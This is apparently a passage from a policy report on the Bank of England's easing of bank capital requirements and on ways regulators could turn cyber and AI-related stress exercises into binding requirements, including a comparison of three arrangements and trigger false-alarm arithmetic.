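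Press figures differed because they covered different parts of the package. Sözcü's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası'ndan piyasalara uyarı geldi* (2026) reported that large banks' Tier 1 requirements would fall by about 0.5 percentage points in normal times, and by up to 0.6 points for banks focused on Britain. Tier 1 is the slightly broader measure of capital that the benchmark uses. The 0.5-point figure includes changes to the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk.

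newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, gave a figure of 0.3 points for the newly announced changes to Pillar 2A, the additional requirements that supervisors set for individual banks. The changes could increase banks' capacity to lend by about £100 billion. The Bank plans to consult on the details in early 2027.

In July, the Bank of England explained that it was trying to maximise long-run economic growth. More capital makes financial crises rarer and less costly, but it also raises the cost of borrowing. The Bank concluded that a benchmark of about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets best balanced these effects, and the November changes bring actual requirements into line with that benchmark.

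The Bank also thought the leverage ratio was having unintended effects. The ratio was meant as a backstop, but it had become the binding limit for three of the seven major banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026). In December 2025, Bailey defended the lower benchmark by saying that banks had come through "very substantial" shocks "robustly", as quoted in City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* (2025).

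Critics disagreed about whether the Bank had eased requirements too little or too much. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, had proposed larger reforms that it said could allow £250 billion of new loans, even if half the capital released went to shareholders. Banks also wanted a lower countercyclical buffer, but the Bank kept it at 2 per cent. It argued that deeper cuts would endanger long-run growth by making banks less able to absorb shocks. Some members of the FPC, however, had feared in July that the changes proposed then might increase borrowing in financial markets and make important British markets less resilient.

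Lowering capital requirements can be consistent with greater cyber risk. A cut of 0.6 percentage points would reduce Harbour Bank's requirement by £600 million, but keeping that capital would not restart its payment system after a cyberattack. The cut is harder to reconcile with the risk of a collapse in AI investment, because capital would help the bank absorb the resulting losses.

The Bank of England can answer that it has tested this danger and found that banks could withstand its July scenario. But in November it warned that AI financing was making stress more likely to spread from one area to another. Staff should check whether the lower requirements would still be enough if AI shares, private credit and government bonds came under stress together.

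### Three possible arrangements

An authority could keep exploratory results permanently separate from requirements, explore first and introduce a binding test later, or announce in advance which signs would trigger a requirement.

| Arrangement | How the authority uses exercises | What it needs to work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent separation | For feedback, research and general guidance | Firms that repair faults voluntarily, and existing rules that cover the worst ones | Firms leave known faults in place |
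| A binding test later | To improve the methods before setting a pass mark | A definition of a reliable method and a date for the decision | The methods never become good enough |
| Announced triggers | To choose the signs and prepare the response | Prompt data that firms can't easily manipulate | The signal comes too late or is a false alarm |

*Permanent separation* gives firms the strongest reason to be frank, provided they trust the promise. Because the authority can't then penalise firms for their results, it needs other ways to encourage repairs. It could publish the share of faults corrected after a year, without naming the participants. This is unlikely to be enough where a repair mainly benefits other firms, as with the shared back-up.

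*A binding test later* requires the authority to define what counts as a mature method before it sees the results. It might wait until banks' loss estimates for the same outage differ by no more than a factor of two, and at least eight in ten rehearsed recoveries take no longer than the banks predicted. The climate exercise, with its tenfold differences, would have failed the first condition. The authority should also promise not to use earlier exploratory answers against the firms that gave them.

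A binding test of recovery times could be ready sooner than one of financial losses, because a bank can rehearse rebuilding a system several times a year. Better records will help too. Araullo reports in *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* that binding rules will tighten the deadlines for reporting incidents from 18 March 2027. In FCA data for 2025, more than 40 per cent of reported cyber incidents involved a third party, so a test that left out suppliers would miss a large part of the problem.

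*Announced triggers* would make Breeden's phrase "when justified" more specific. For example, an authority could announce that large banks must build stand-in payment systems within a year if attackers use newly published flaws to break into three banks in one quarter. Banks would know the consequence in advance, and some might start building early.

A trigger can give a false alarm, however. If a sign has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Waiting for the sign to appear in two consecutive quarters reduces that chance to under 5 per cent but delays the response by three months. At the pace METR estimated in early 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow by about two-thirds in that time.

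Changes in reporting can also set off a trigger. The FCA received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, according to The Paypers. If an authority set the trigger at 60 a month, the new reporting rules could push the monthly total past 60 in the spring of 2027, even if attacks had not become more common. The authority should wait for several months of data under the new rules before choosing the trigger level.

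A year is also a long time to spend building a stand-in system if the sign appears only after attackers have broken into three banks. An earlier sign, such as a model completing the same kind of attack in a government test, would give banks more time but produce more false alarms. The authority could match its requirements to the strength of the evidence. If a model completes the attack in a test, banks could be required to design the stand-in, which costs relatively little, and they could be required to build it only after real attacks.
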